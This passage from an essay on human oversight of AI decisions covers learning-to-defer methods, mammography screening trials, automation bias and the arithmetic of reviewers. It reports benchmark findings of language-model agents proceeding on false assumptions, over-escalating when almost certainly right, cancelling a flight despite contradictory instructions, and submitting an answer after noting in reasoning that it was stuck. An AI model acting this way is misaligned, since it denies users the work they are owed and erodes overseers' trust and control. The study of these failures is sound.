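Together, the two terms make the system refer a case when the person is more likely to be right than the system's likeliest answer. Let *q* be the person's chance of being right on cases like *x*. Averaged over many such cases, the first term weights the −log of each answer's share by the probability that the answer is true, and the second weights the −log of referral's share by *q*. These weights add up to 1 + *q*. The sum is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights, so the best share for each answer is its probability divided by 1 + *q*, and the best share for referral is *q* divided by 1 + *q*. Because the divisor is the same, the option with the highest probability of being right gets the largest share. In the middle group, the likeliest answer gets 0.85 ÷ 1.92 = 0.44 and referral gets 0.92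 ÷ 1.92 = 0.48, so the system refers. In the low-confidence group, the likeliest answer gets 0.39 and referral gets 0.35, so it doesn't.

Joint training can do better than the simpler method of training the classifier on its own, estimating the person's reliability separately and comparing the two. The simpler method would work just as well with a perfect classifier, but Mozannar and Sontag give an example where it fails because the classifier is too simple. The cases come from two groups, the person is always right about the larger one, and the classifier can only separate answers with a straight line. A classifier trained on everyone is a compromise that probably fits neither group, while one trained jointly can ignore the larger group and fit the smaller one well. Mozannar and Sontag also add an adjustable weight, α, to the first term on records where the person was right. Setting α below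 1 reduces the influence of these records on the classifier's training. The best classifier for a team may therefore perform poorly alone, which is a problem if the person is ever away.

### Several experts and changing experts

With several experts, the system adds each expert's chance of error to their fee and picks the expert with the lowest total. For example, a junior radiologist who gets 10% of a type of image wrong and has a fee of 0.01 (total 0.11) is a better choice than a senior one who gets 6% wrong and has a fee of 0.06 (total 0.12). In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let the system also choose what extra information to buy for the expert, such as further details of a suspicious transaction. Information is worth buying if it reduces that expert's expected error by more than it costs. They also show that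 one natural way to train the system to make both choices can lead it to select the wrong expert, because an expensive source of information counts against an expert even if the system would never buy it.

People's accuracy also changes, for instance when they get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) replaces the person's fixed chance of being right with one that changes over time. A network estimates this chance from the outcomes of the person's recent decisions. The method was more accurate than ordinary learning to defer in tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. In real use, the system would get feedback only on cases it had referred, and only if somebody later checked the person's answers.

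Online learning has no separate training stage, so the system improves as cases arrive. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study a version where experts can come and go, and the system gets feedback only on whether the answer it used was right. It must therefore sometimes choose at random to test the alternatives. They prove that the system's total shortfall over *T* cases, compared with the best rule of the same kind in hindsight, grows no faster than *T* to the power of two-thirds. The guaranteed limit on the shortfall per case shrinks as cases accumulate, but halving it takes eight times as many cases. Random choices do little harm when the system recommends films, but they are harder to defend when they send a patient's case to a decision-maker the system currently rates as worse.

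### How the choice fails

All these rules depend on estimates that can be wrong. The best-known problem is overconfidence. A model is calibrated if, among the cases it rates as 80% certain, it is right 80% of the time. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that a constant error in confidence moves the threshold by the same amount. If a model's confidence is 10 points too high and it is instructed to refer anything below 90%, it will refer only cases where its accuracy is below 80%. In the 1,000-case example, suppose the machine reports 93% confidence on the middle group, where it is right 85% of the time. Because 93% is higher than the person's 92%, the machine keeps all 200 cases, and the total drops back to 916.

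A constant bias in the machine's confidence causes fewer problems for selective prediction than for learning to defer. Selective prediction needs only a score that ranks the cases correctly, because a threshold chosen on labelled cases compensates for the bias. Learning to defer compares the machine with a person, so the level of confidence has to be right as well as the order. A hospital that moves to learning to defer, the more sophisticated method, therefore depends more on calibration.

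*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject a case, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous if similar cases in the training data had different answers. The model's confidence should then be low, and Chow's rule works as intended. A case is novel if the training data contained few or no similar cases. Chow's rule can miss these cases because a softmax must divide a total of 1 among the available answers, even if none of them is right. A network trained only on cats, trucks and eight other classes must label a giraffe as one of them, and it may do so with high confidence. A program trained on images of adult chests could make the same mistake with a child's.

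Engineers can add a separate check for cases that are far from the training data. The check shows that the machine is unreliable on these cases, but not that a person would do better, since there are no records of the person's decisions on them either. Punzi and colleagues note that a shift in the incoming data, unlike an isolated odd case, causes consistent failures. For example, after a hospital replaces its scanner, its program might wrongly clear the same kind of image every day.

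Even a perfectly calibrated machine makes some errors with high confidence. In the example, it is wrong on 14 of the 700 cases it rates as 98% certain. Referring all 700 to a person would result in 42 fewer correct answers overall, and the confidence score can't distinguish the 14 errors from the other 686 cases. A hospital needs another way to find such errors, such as having radiologists read a sample of the cleared images.

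A better model could remove some of these errors, but not those that depend on a fact outside the record. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that the expert may have information the system lacks, and that it is hard to decide when to refer a case without seeing that information. The rejector can learn that radiologists tend to do well on a certain kind of image, but not that a particular patient's doctor has just discovered something important. Meehl's broken leg is such a fact, because if the record doesn't mention the injury, the rejector can't use it to decide whether to refer the case. This is a serious weakness in the second premise, since unrecorded facts are one of the best reasons to involve a person. Where those facts matter, a person has to be able to start the referral.

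The last problem is a shortage of data. To learn when to defer, the system needs records that contain the case, the true answer and the person's own decision, including records of easy cases that the machine will later handle itself. If a hospital uses the radiologist's report as the true answer, the radiologist appears to be right on every record, and the rule refers every case to the radiologist. The hospital therefore needs a separate source for the true answer, such as a CT scan or the patient's later history.

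It also needs many such records. With 50 decisions from the middle group, the margin of error on the person's 92% is about 7.5 percentage points either way, more than the 7-point gap the rule depends on. With 200 decisions, it is still almost 4 points. The bail researchers had the same difficulty when they tried to identify the better judges. Partly for this reason, much of the research uses simulated people. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on chest X-rays with artificial experts, as did Mou and colleagues. Their results show that the methods can learn from a simulated person who behaves as programmed, but they give much less evidence of how the methods would work with a real radiology department.

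### Whether language models know when to ask

Language models working as agents can take many steps with software tools and stop to ask a person at any point. They have no explicit rule for when to ask unless somebody adds one, so researchers have to infer from their behaviour when they will. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this for eight models. Each model predicted an outcome, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate to a human. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases. By varying that figure, the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

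This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family. For two others it was above 100%, so they tended to escalate even when the accuracy figure suggested they were almost certainly right. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. When the researchers left the accuracy figure out, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case.

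If an error carries four times the penalty of an escalation, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 75%. By that standard, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 64.7% of the time, rising to 87.1% when the prompt stated the penalties and the model had more room to reason. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose correctly almost every time after being trained to work through the calculation, but only when the prompt included its accuracy. It had not learned how reliable it was, so without that figure it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

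Asking for help is harder when the model must first notice that information is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each. One database question, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The model could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplied the missing information only if a question was about one of the gaps. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

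| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Missing one gap is enough to fail a task, but the models missed many. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 61%. Asking more questions would not have been enough, because only about half of most models' questions were relevant. The GPT models mostly went ahead on false assumptions, while Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

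*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when they should. It used 263 pairs of tasks that were identical except for one change that made it wrong to go ahead, such as a contradiction in the files. To pass a pair, an agent had to complete the first task and either refuse the second or ask about it, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. Some cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen the evidence.

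Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, but greater ability alone may not fix the problem. Liu and colleagues found almost no relation between whether a model could complete a task and whether it stopped on the altered version. Newer Claude and Gemini models had become better at stopping, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at acting and worse at stopping. Training models directly to ask good questions looks more promising. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks. But their simulated colleague answers every relevant question correctly, so this training can teach a model when it needs help but not when a person is likely to be wrong.

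## How well people decide the cases handed to them

A referral rule can pick the right X-rays and still leave patients worse off if the radiologist gets them wrong. The third premise of the corrective argument is that the person decides referred cases well without a machine's answer to rely on. The best related evidence comes from breast screening. In Sweden and the United Kingdom, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although fewer than ten in every thousand women turn out to have cancer, so much of that reading could be saved.

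### Screening trials

In the largest randomised trial, MASAI, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. About 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

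*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) brings together the trial's three analyses. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and did 44.2% less reading. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but chance could easily explain the difference, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. This range rules out an increase of 20% or more, which was the researchers' aim. With AI support, screening also caught a larger share of all cancers (80.5% against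 73.8%) with no rise in false alarms.

The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* points out that the trial covered one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and that most of the radiologists were experienced. Sánchez adds that none of the analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis. The bigger limitation for the fallback design is that a radiologist read every mammogram with the software's marks available, so MASAI cannot separate the benefit of sending risky images to a second reader from the benefit of the marks.

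A Spanish trial came closer to a true fallback. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), software cleared low-risk mammograms without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Radiologists also read all 31,301 women's mammograms in the standard way, so the researchers could compare the two strategies on the same women. The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. According to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, it also raised recalls, in which a woman has to come back for more tests, from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is seven more women per 1,000, an increase that exceeded the trial's limit. Both increases came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional version, detection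 and recall stayed about the same.

Larger studies without random assignment also favour AI support. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, in a German study of 463,094 women, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while the reading workload fell by a third. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises caution about audits that compare a programme before and after it adopts AI, and reports that only one randomised trial has shown increased detection. In November 2026, England started a trial that should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

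None of these studies shows how well radiologists decide referred images without AI help, and hospitals can no longer assume that radiologists are more accurate than AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's software with the first human reader on 115,973 British mammograms. The software caught 54.1% of the cancers and the reader 43.7%, counting cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, and their specificity was nearly the same. A machine that is better on average may still be worse than radiologists on the cases it refers, but this needs to be tested.

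The most direct check so far replayed old cases with CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on an AI's reading of a scan and when to leave the decision to clinicians (Google DeepMind, 2023). On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than double reading without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' work by about two-thirds. Google DeepMind describes the settings as hypothetical. The calculation used radiologists' answers from their normal work and assumed they would have answered the same way if they had seen only the referred mammograms.

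### What the averages show

Hundreds of experiments have tested people working with AI in other fields. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear. The October 2026 run combines 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Each effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

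On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, that is enough to lift an average person to about the 70th percentile of those working alone. But the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35), so there was no synergy. In 2024 the same researchers had analysed 370 effect sizes, mostly from older kinds of AI, and found the same pattern (*g* = 0.64 and −0.23). They had also found that combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. The two sets of studies hardly overlap, so the lack of synergy has persisted as the technology changed.

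The two averages in the 2026 analysis are based on very different amounts of evidence. Only 171 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. A hospital with a fallback design needs this evidence to know whether adding people improves on the AI alone. The remaining effect sizes can only show whether AI helps people.

Neither average measures referral. The 2026 analysis includes only generative AI, so it leaves out programs that simply sort X-rays. It also pools many ways of working together, including ones where a person sees the AI's answer and may be misled by it. Under referral, either the person or the AI decides each case, not both. If a hospital knew exactly how accurate each was on every kind of case, referral could never do worse than the better of the two, because the hospital could refer everything or nothing. Worse results would mean that the hospital's estimates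 were wrong, or that people had become less accurate since it made them.

One finding does bear on referral. Combinations did better against both yardsticks when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. In addition, AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

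### How much a team can gain

Some recent mathematics helps to explain why synergy is rare. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, record whether the person, the machine and the final decision are each right or wrong. A team beats its machine only if it corrects more of the machine's mistakes than it spoils of its right answers:

*gain over the machine = machine's mistakes that the team gets right − machine's right answers that the team gets wrong*

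The same must be true of the person's answers for the team to beat the person. Campagner and colleagues apply this to decisions that combine two judgements, but the arithmetic also applies to referral. In the 1,000-case example, the best policy was to refer the 200 middling cases, where the machine is 85% accurate and the person 92%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the person corrects about 28 of the machine's mistakes and replaces about 14 of its right answers with wrong ones, for a net gain of 14 correct answers.

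A better rule would refer only the 28. How much any rule could gain depends on how much the two sets of mistakes overlap, since referral cannot help when both are wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated within each of the three groups, both are wrong on about 22 of the 1,000 cases, and a perfect rule would give 978 correct decisions. If the mistakes overlap as much as is possible given the figures, both are wrong on 70, and even a perfect rule would give only 930 correct decisions, which the hospital already achieves by referring the middle group.

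Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, prove a stricter limit for a simplified model. Once the correlation between the person's mistakes and the machine's passes a threshold, no rule based on their two answers and confidence scores, which they take to include learned deferral, can beat the better of the two. At that point, most disagreements are cases where both are close to guessing. Their simple formula for the threshold holds only when both are barely better than chance, so a hospital could not use it to calculate its own limit. The proof also does not cover discussions in which people and machines reach answers that neither had at the start.

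A very accurate reviewer may add little if they make the same mistakes as the machine. For example, a radiologist who labelled the training images has probably passed on some blind spots to the program.

### When the pile changes the reader

CoDoC's replay and the learning-to-defer rule both treat a person's accuracy on a given kind of case as fixed. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the referral rule can change that accuracy.

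The researchers first examined which cases three common rules refer to people. In one set of chest X-rays, only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When each rule was set to refer 10% of all images, it referred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. The program had been trained on few examples of collapsed lungs, so its predictions for them were less certain. If collapsed lungs are just as rare among new patients, 100 referred images would include 12 to 15 of them, compared with about three in 100 images picked at random.

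Most images in that pile would still show no collapsed lung. A pile can become far more lopsided when one type of case is rare in training but common in use. The researchers trained programs to sort galaxies into smooth and non-smooth, and cut the number of training examples of one type. Under two of the three rules, that type's share of the referred pictures rose from just over half to about 90%. A hospital might get a similar pile if it trained its program on healthy outpatients and then used it on a ward of sick patients.

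For the experiment, 226 people recruited online each sorted 150 galaxy pictures that one of the rules had referred. One group saw equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies, another saw 90% smooth ones, and a third saw 90% non-smooth ones. All had the same instructions, and nobody found out whether their answers were right.

People were less accurate on whichever type of galaxy they saw most often. The balanced group got 72% of the smooth galaxies right, while the group that saw mostly smooth galaxies got 62% right. Over all the pictures, the two unbalanced groups scored 65% and 66%, against 75% for the balanced group. The test for an overall difference between the groups was not significant, so the evidence is for a drop on the common type rather than a general loss of ability. But when 90% of a person's cases are one type, that drop affects most of their work. Accuracy did not change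 during the session, so fatigue is an unlikely cause.

Going by earlier research, people should have been worse at the rare galaxies. When a target appears in no more than about one image in ten, people tend to miss it. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in airport security and breast screening.

Pesenti and colleagues prefer another explanation, the test-taker's effect. A student who has answered C five times in a row may begin to doubt the sixth C and change it, because they don't expect right answers to form such a pattern. Someone who has just called twelve galaxies smooth may feel that a non-smooth one is due. In the lopsided groups, the longer people had been giving the same answer, the less often they were right when they switched. The balanced group showed no such decline.

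This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some decline would appear even if nobody paid attention to runs. When 90% of the galaxies are smooth, a long run of identical answers is usually a run of "smooth". The answer that ends the run is then "non-smooth", which is often wrong because non-smooth galaxies are rare. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory, and the main result does not depend on it.

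It is also unclear how far the result applies to radiologists, who know that most diseases are rare and would not expect an even split. If mistaken expectations cause the drop, telling reviewers that the mix is uneven may be enough to fix it, which Pesenti and colleagues suggest but did not test. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people felt more capable and more satisfied with cases that an AI had passed to them than with cases chosen at random.

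A drop like the one in the experiment would cancel the benefit of referral. In the 1,000-case example, referring the middle group raised the number of right answers from 916 to 930. Suppose the person's accuracy on those 200 cases falls from 92% to 84% once they see only such cases. They then get 168 right instead of 184, which lowers the total to 914. The hospital would have done better to leave every case to the machine, but it would not know this if it relied on the old figure of 92%.

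### Fatigue

A person's accuracy can also change within a morning. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In a much easier task, labelling everyday photographs, Mou and colleagues found nine people who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points in the second half of their session.

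Suppose the person in the 1,000-case example gets 92% of the middle group right in the morning and 80% in the afternoon, with 100 cases in each. Referring all 200 gives 918 correct decisions in total. Referring only the morning cases gives 923, because the machine gets 85% of the afternoon cases right.

Mou and colleagues' method, which estimates a person's current accuracy from recent results, makes this kind of adjustment automatically. It referred fewer X-rays to a simulated radiologist as the radiologist grew tired. The researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gains on X-rays are probably larger than a hospital would get. In a more convincing test, they replayed the labels that three real people had given to photographs. The method was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points more accurate than ordinary learning to defer, though the smallest gain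 could have been chance.

Mou and colleagues suggest referring an occasional case even to a tired person, since the system cannot otherwise detect when they have recovered. They also warn that the machine takes over more cases when it rates the person as less reliable, which reduces oversight if the machine is wrong. Shorter sessions might solve the same problem without moving work to the machine.

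### Queues

Even an accurate reviewer is of little use if nobody can reach them in time. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random and reading times that vary widely around an average. In that model:

*average time to completion = average reading time ÷ (1 − load)*

The load is the share of the reviewer's time that incoming cases take up. Time to completion includes both the wait and the reading.

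| Load | Average time to completion | If a reading takes 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 reading times | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 5 reading times | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 10 reading times | 1 hour |
| 95% | 20 reading times | 2 hours |
| 99% | 100 reading times | 10 hours |

A radiologist who can read 250 cases a day and receives 200 has a load of 80%. Another 38 referrals a day would raise the load to 95%, and the average case would take four times as long from referral to completed reading. At 100%, the queue keeps growing.

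Referrals can rise suddenly when the incoming images change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography software at 12 British sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the images differed enough from earlier ones that the system's thresholds needed resetting. In live use, a badly set threshold could send radiologists far more cases than they had planned for. In the same research, replacing one of the two readers with the software also meant that a third expert had to settle disagreements more often, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*. Total reading time still fell by 32% in a simulation, but a hospital would need enough experts to settle the disagreements.

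Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best referral rule for a language model whose experts have a queue. It resembles Chow's rule, except that the price of a referral depends on how many cases are already waiting:

*refer when chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake > cost of a review + cost of the extra waiting it causes*

The model might refer a case on a quiet day but decide an identical case itself on a busy one. When the queue is full, it refers nothing. This keeps the total cost as low as possible, but two patients with identical images could get different treatment because one came in at a busy time. The model also decides its riskiest cases alone during a surge, when its confidence may be least reliable.

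The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, and it can learn this only from referred cases that an expert has already reviewed. If its first estimate is too optimistic, it stops referring the cases that would have corrected it. Saketos and colleagues therefore start with a pessimistic estimate, so the system refers more cases at first and fewer as the reviews come back. In a test on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account did not help when the experts could keep up, but it helped a great deal when they could not.

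Saketos and colleagues build on work by Lykouris and Weng (2025), whose system trains its classifier on completed reviews while deciding which cases people review and in what order. Lykouris and Weng compare its performance with an ideal in which reviewers handle every accepted case immediately. Saketos and colleagues instead use the best policy with the same queue as their benchmark, which is a fairer test of what a busy department could achieve.

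Their model assumes that experts are always right, so a long queue only causes delay. In practice, a radiologist with a long queue may hurry and make more mistakes, so past a certain point, sending more cases to a person can make the whole system less accurate. Suppose the person in the 1,000-case example reads with 92% accuracy when given 100 of the middling cases, but only 84% when given all 200. Referring 100 and leaving the other 100 to the machine gives 923 right answers, while referring all 200 gives 914.

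### When referral is adequate

If the aim is accuracy, referral is an adequate fallback under these conditions:

- The person is right more often than the machine would be on the referred cases themselves, by enough to justify the reading time.
- The hospital has measured the person's accuracy since referral began, with the current mix of cases and working hours, and has checked it against something other than the person's own reports.
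- The person has information that the machine lacks, or at least tends to make different mistakes.
- Reviewers know roughly what mix of cases to expect, and the hospital limits referrals to the number they can read carefully.
- Reviewers have enough spare time for a bad day, and there is a safe default for cases they have not reached. A mammogram can usually wait until tomorrow, but a self-driving car that needs help in traffic cannot.
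- Someone regularly reads a sample of the cases that the machine clears.
- Doctors and patients can refer a case themselves when they know something that is not in the record.

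## Whether people catch the errors in what a machine proposes

In approval, the person sees the machine's answer before deciding and has to judge whether it is right. Someone who reads X-rays well may still be bad at judging a machine's readings, so the third premise, that the person decides well, needs a separate test for approval.

### The reviewer's arithmetic

Suppose a hospital's machine gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer corrects 60% of its 50 errors but wrongly overturns 4% of its 950 right answers. The reviewer fixes 30 cases and spoils 38, so the hospital pays for 1,000 reviews and ends up with 942 right answers, eight fewer than the machine got alone. The hospital might not notice, because someone who catches most of the machine's mistakes seems like a good reviewer.

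Like any team, the reviewer and the machine gain only if they fix more than they spoil, which sets a limit on wrongful overrides:

*break-even rate = errors the reviewer corrects ÷ machine's right answers*

In the example it is 30 ÷ 950, or about 3.2%. The table keeps the reviewer the same and changes the machine.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected (60%) | Break-even rate | Net effect if the reviewer spoils 4% |
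|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 6.7% | 24 more right |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 3.2% | 8 fewer right |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 0.6% | 34 fewer right |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.06% | 39 fewer right |

As a machine gets more accurate, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake. With a machine that is 99% accurate, even a reviewer who catches every error will lower the overall accuracy if they overturn more than about 1% of the right answers.

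The table gives all mistakes equal weight. Suppose a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm, every error the reviewer corrects is a missed tumour, and every correct answer they spoil becomes a false alarm. The break-even rate at 95% accuracy is then about 32%. A review can therefore be worth having even if it lowers the number of correct answers. But the hospital has to decide which errors it wants the reviewer to catch, and check that the reviewer isn't turning correct warnings into missed tumours.

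### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

The 60% in the example can vary for the same reviewer, and automation bias can push it much lower. Researchers distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. In an error of commission, the person follows the machine's wrong answer despite evidence against it, as when a radiologist calls a harmless shadow a tumour because the software marked it. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the machine didn't flag it, such as a tumour in an unmarked part of the image. Omissions are probably harder to guard against, since the screen shows nothing to disagree with.

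Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced ones' from 79.7% to 19.8%. If an inexperienced reader did as badly with a machine that was 95% accurate, they would correct about ten of its 50 errors, and the break-even rate would drop to about 1%. The real figure could well be different, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made many wrong.

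Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". A company installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises her central point: as the machine can do more, the operator loses skill and awareness of the situation, and is less prepared to step in when it matters.

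A reviewer's awareness can fade long before their skill does. Someone who reviews 200 cases a day from a machine that is 99.9% accurate will encounter an error about once every five working days. Errors this rare are easy to miss because of the prevalence effect. A better machine therefore lowers the break-even rate and probably also the share of errors the reviewer catches.

### Doctors and a failing machine

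In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when an accurate AI system starts to fail. They recruited 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors still under supervision and 11 experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI, after reading that it had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The researchers set the AI's suggestions so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

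Half the participants saw the AI's suggestion before they heard the recording. The others had to give their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion. Requiring an answer first is a cognitive forcing technique, meant to make people think about the evidence before the suggestion can sway them. The researchers expected it to help.

In the first block, participants got 81% of the sounds right, although simply agreeing with the AI would have given them 90%. They must have overturned at least about 9.5% of its right answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors. That is well above the break-even rate of 6.7% for a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors of a machine this accurate.

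In the last block, every suggestion was wrong, so the participants' score of 58% equals the share of errors they rejected. From the second block on, participants were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people without it, judging by the first answers of those who had to answer alone first. The accuracy of those first answers did not fall significantly during the session, so people who could still hear the difference between a normal and an abnormal heart gave up right answers when the AI disagreed.

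In the last block, participants who had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion ended up with 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the suggestion first. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people lost confidence in themselves sooner than they lost trust in the AI. A doctor who hears a murmur may start to doubt their own ears when a system with a reported accuracy of 96% contradicts them for the fifth time. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, though 18 said they had noticed when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

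A real system would rarely fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and real doctors would have the patient in front of them. The blocks always came in the same order, which may explain some of the change. But experience made no difference to the results, and participants could replay each recording as often as they liked. Another 2026 study, *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute), reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

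Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The stricter one requires the person and the AI together to do better than the AI alone, and the looser one requires them to do no worse than the person alone. Their participants failed the stricter standard while the AI was good, which is also the usual result in meta-analyses. They failed the looser one once the AI was bad.

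### The same grade from a colleague or an AI

The heart-sound experiment cannot show whether people defer to AI in particular or to any second opinion. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated the two by changing only the stated source of a proposed grade. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with five answers, each marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2. They told each teacher, at random, that the proposed grade came from either "a colleague" or "an algorithmic grading system". The teachers then gave their own grade.

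A teacher who left the proposed 5 unchanged was three points off. When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.59 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too lenient, teachers were off by an average of 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

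The larger failure is that teachers did not fully correct wrong grades under either label. The marked answers made the fair grade easy to work out, but when a colleague's grade was too harsh, teachers' errors still averaged nearly half of the original three points. When it was too lenient, they averaged almost two-thirds. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this pull towards a number one has already seen. The AI label strengthened it in only one direction, so replacing the AI with a human assistant would not make review reliable.

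Why the label mattered is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers leave a strict AI's grades alone because it seems competent and accountable. But teachers on average rated even the strict AI as less able than the colleague, and they gave these ratings after they had finished grading. The effect seemed strongest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. If this pattern is real, a school that picks its most enthusiastic users of AI to check an AI's grades may be picking the wrong people.

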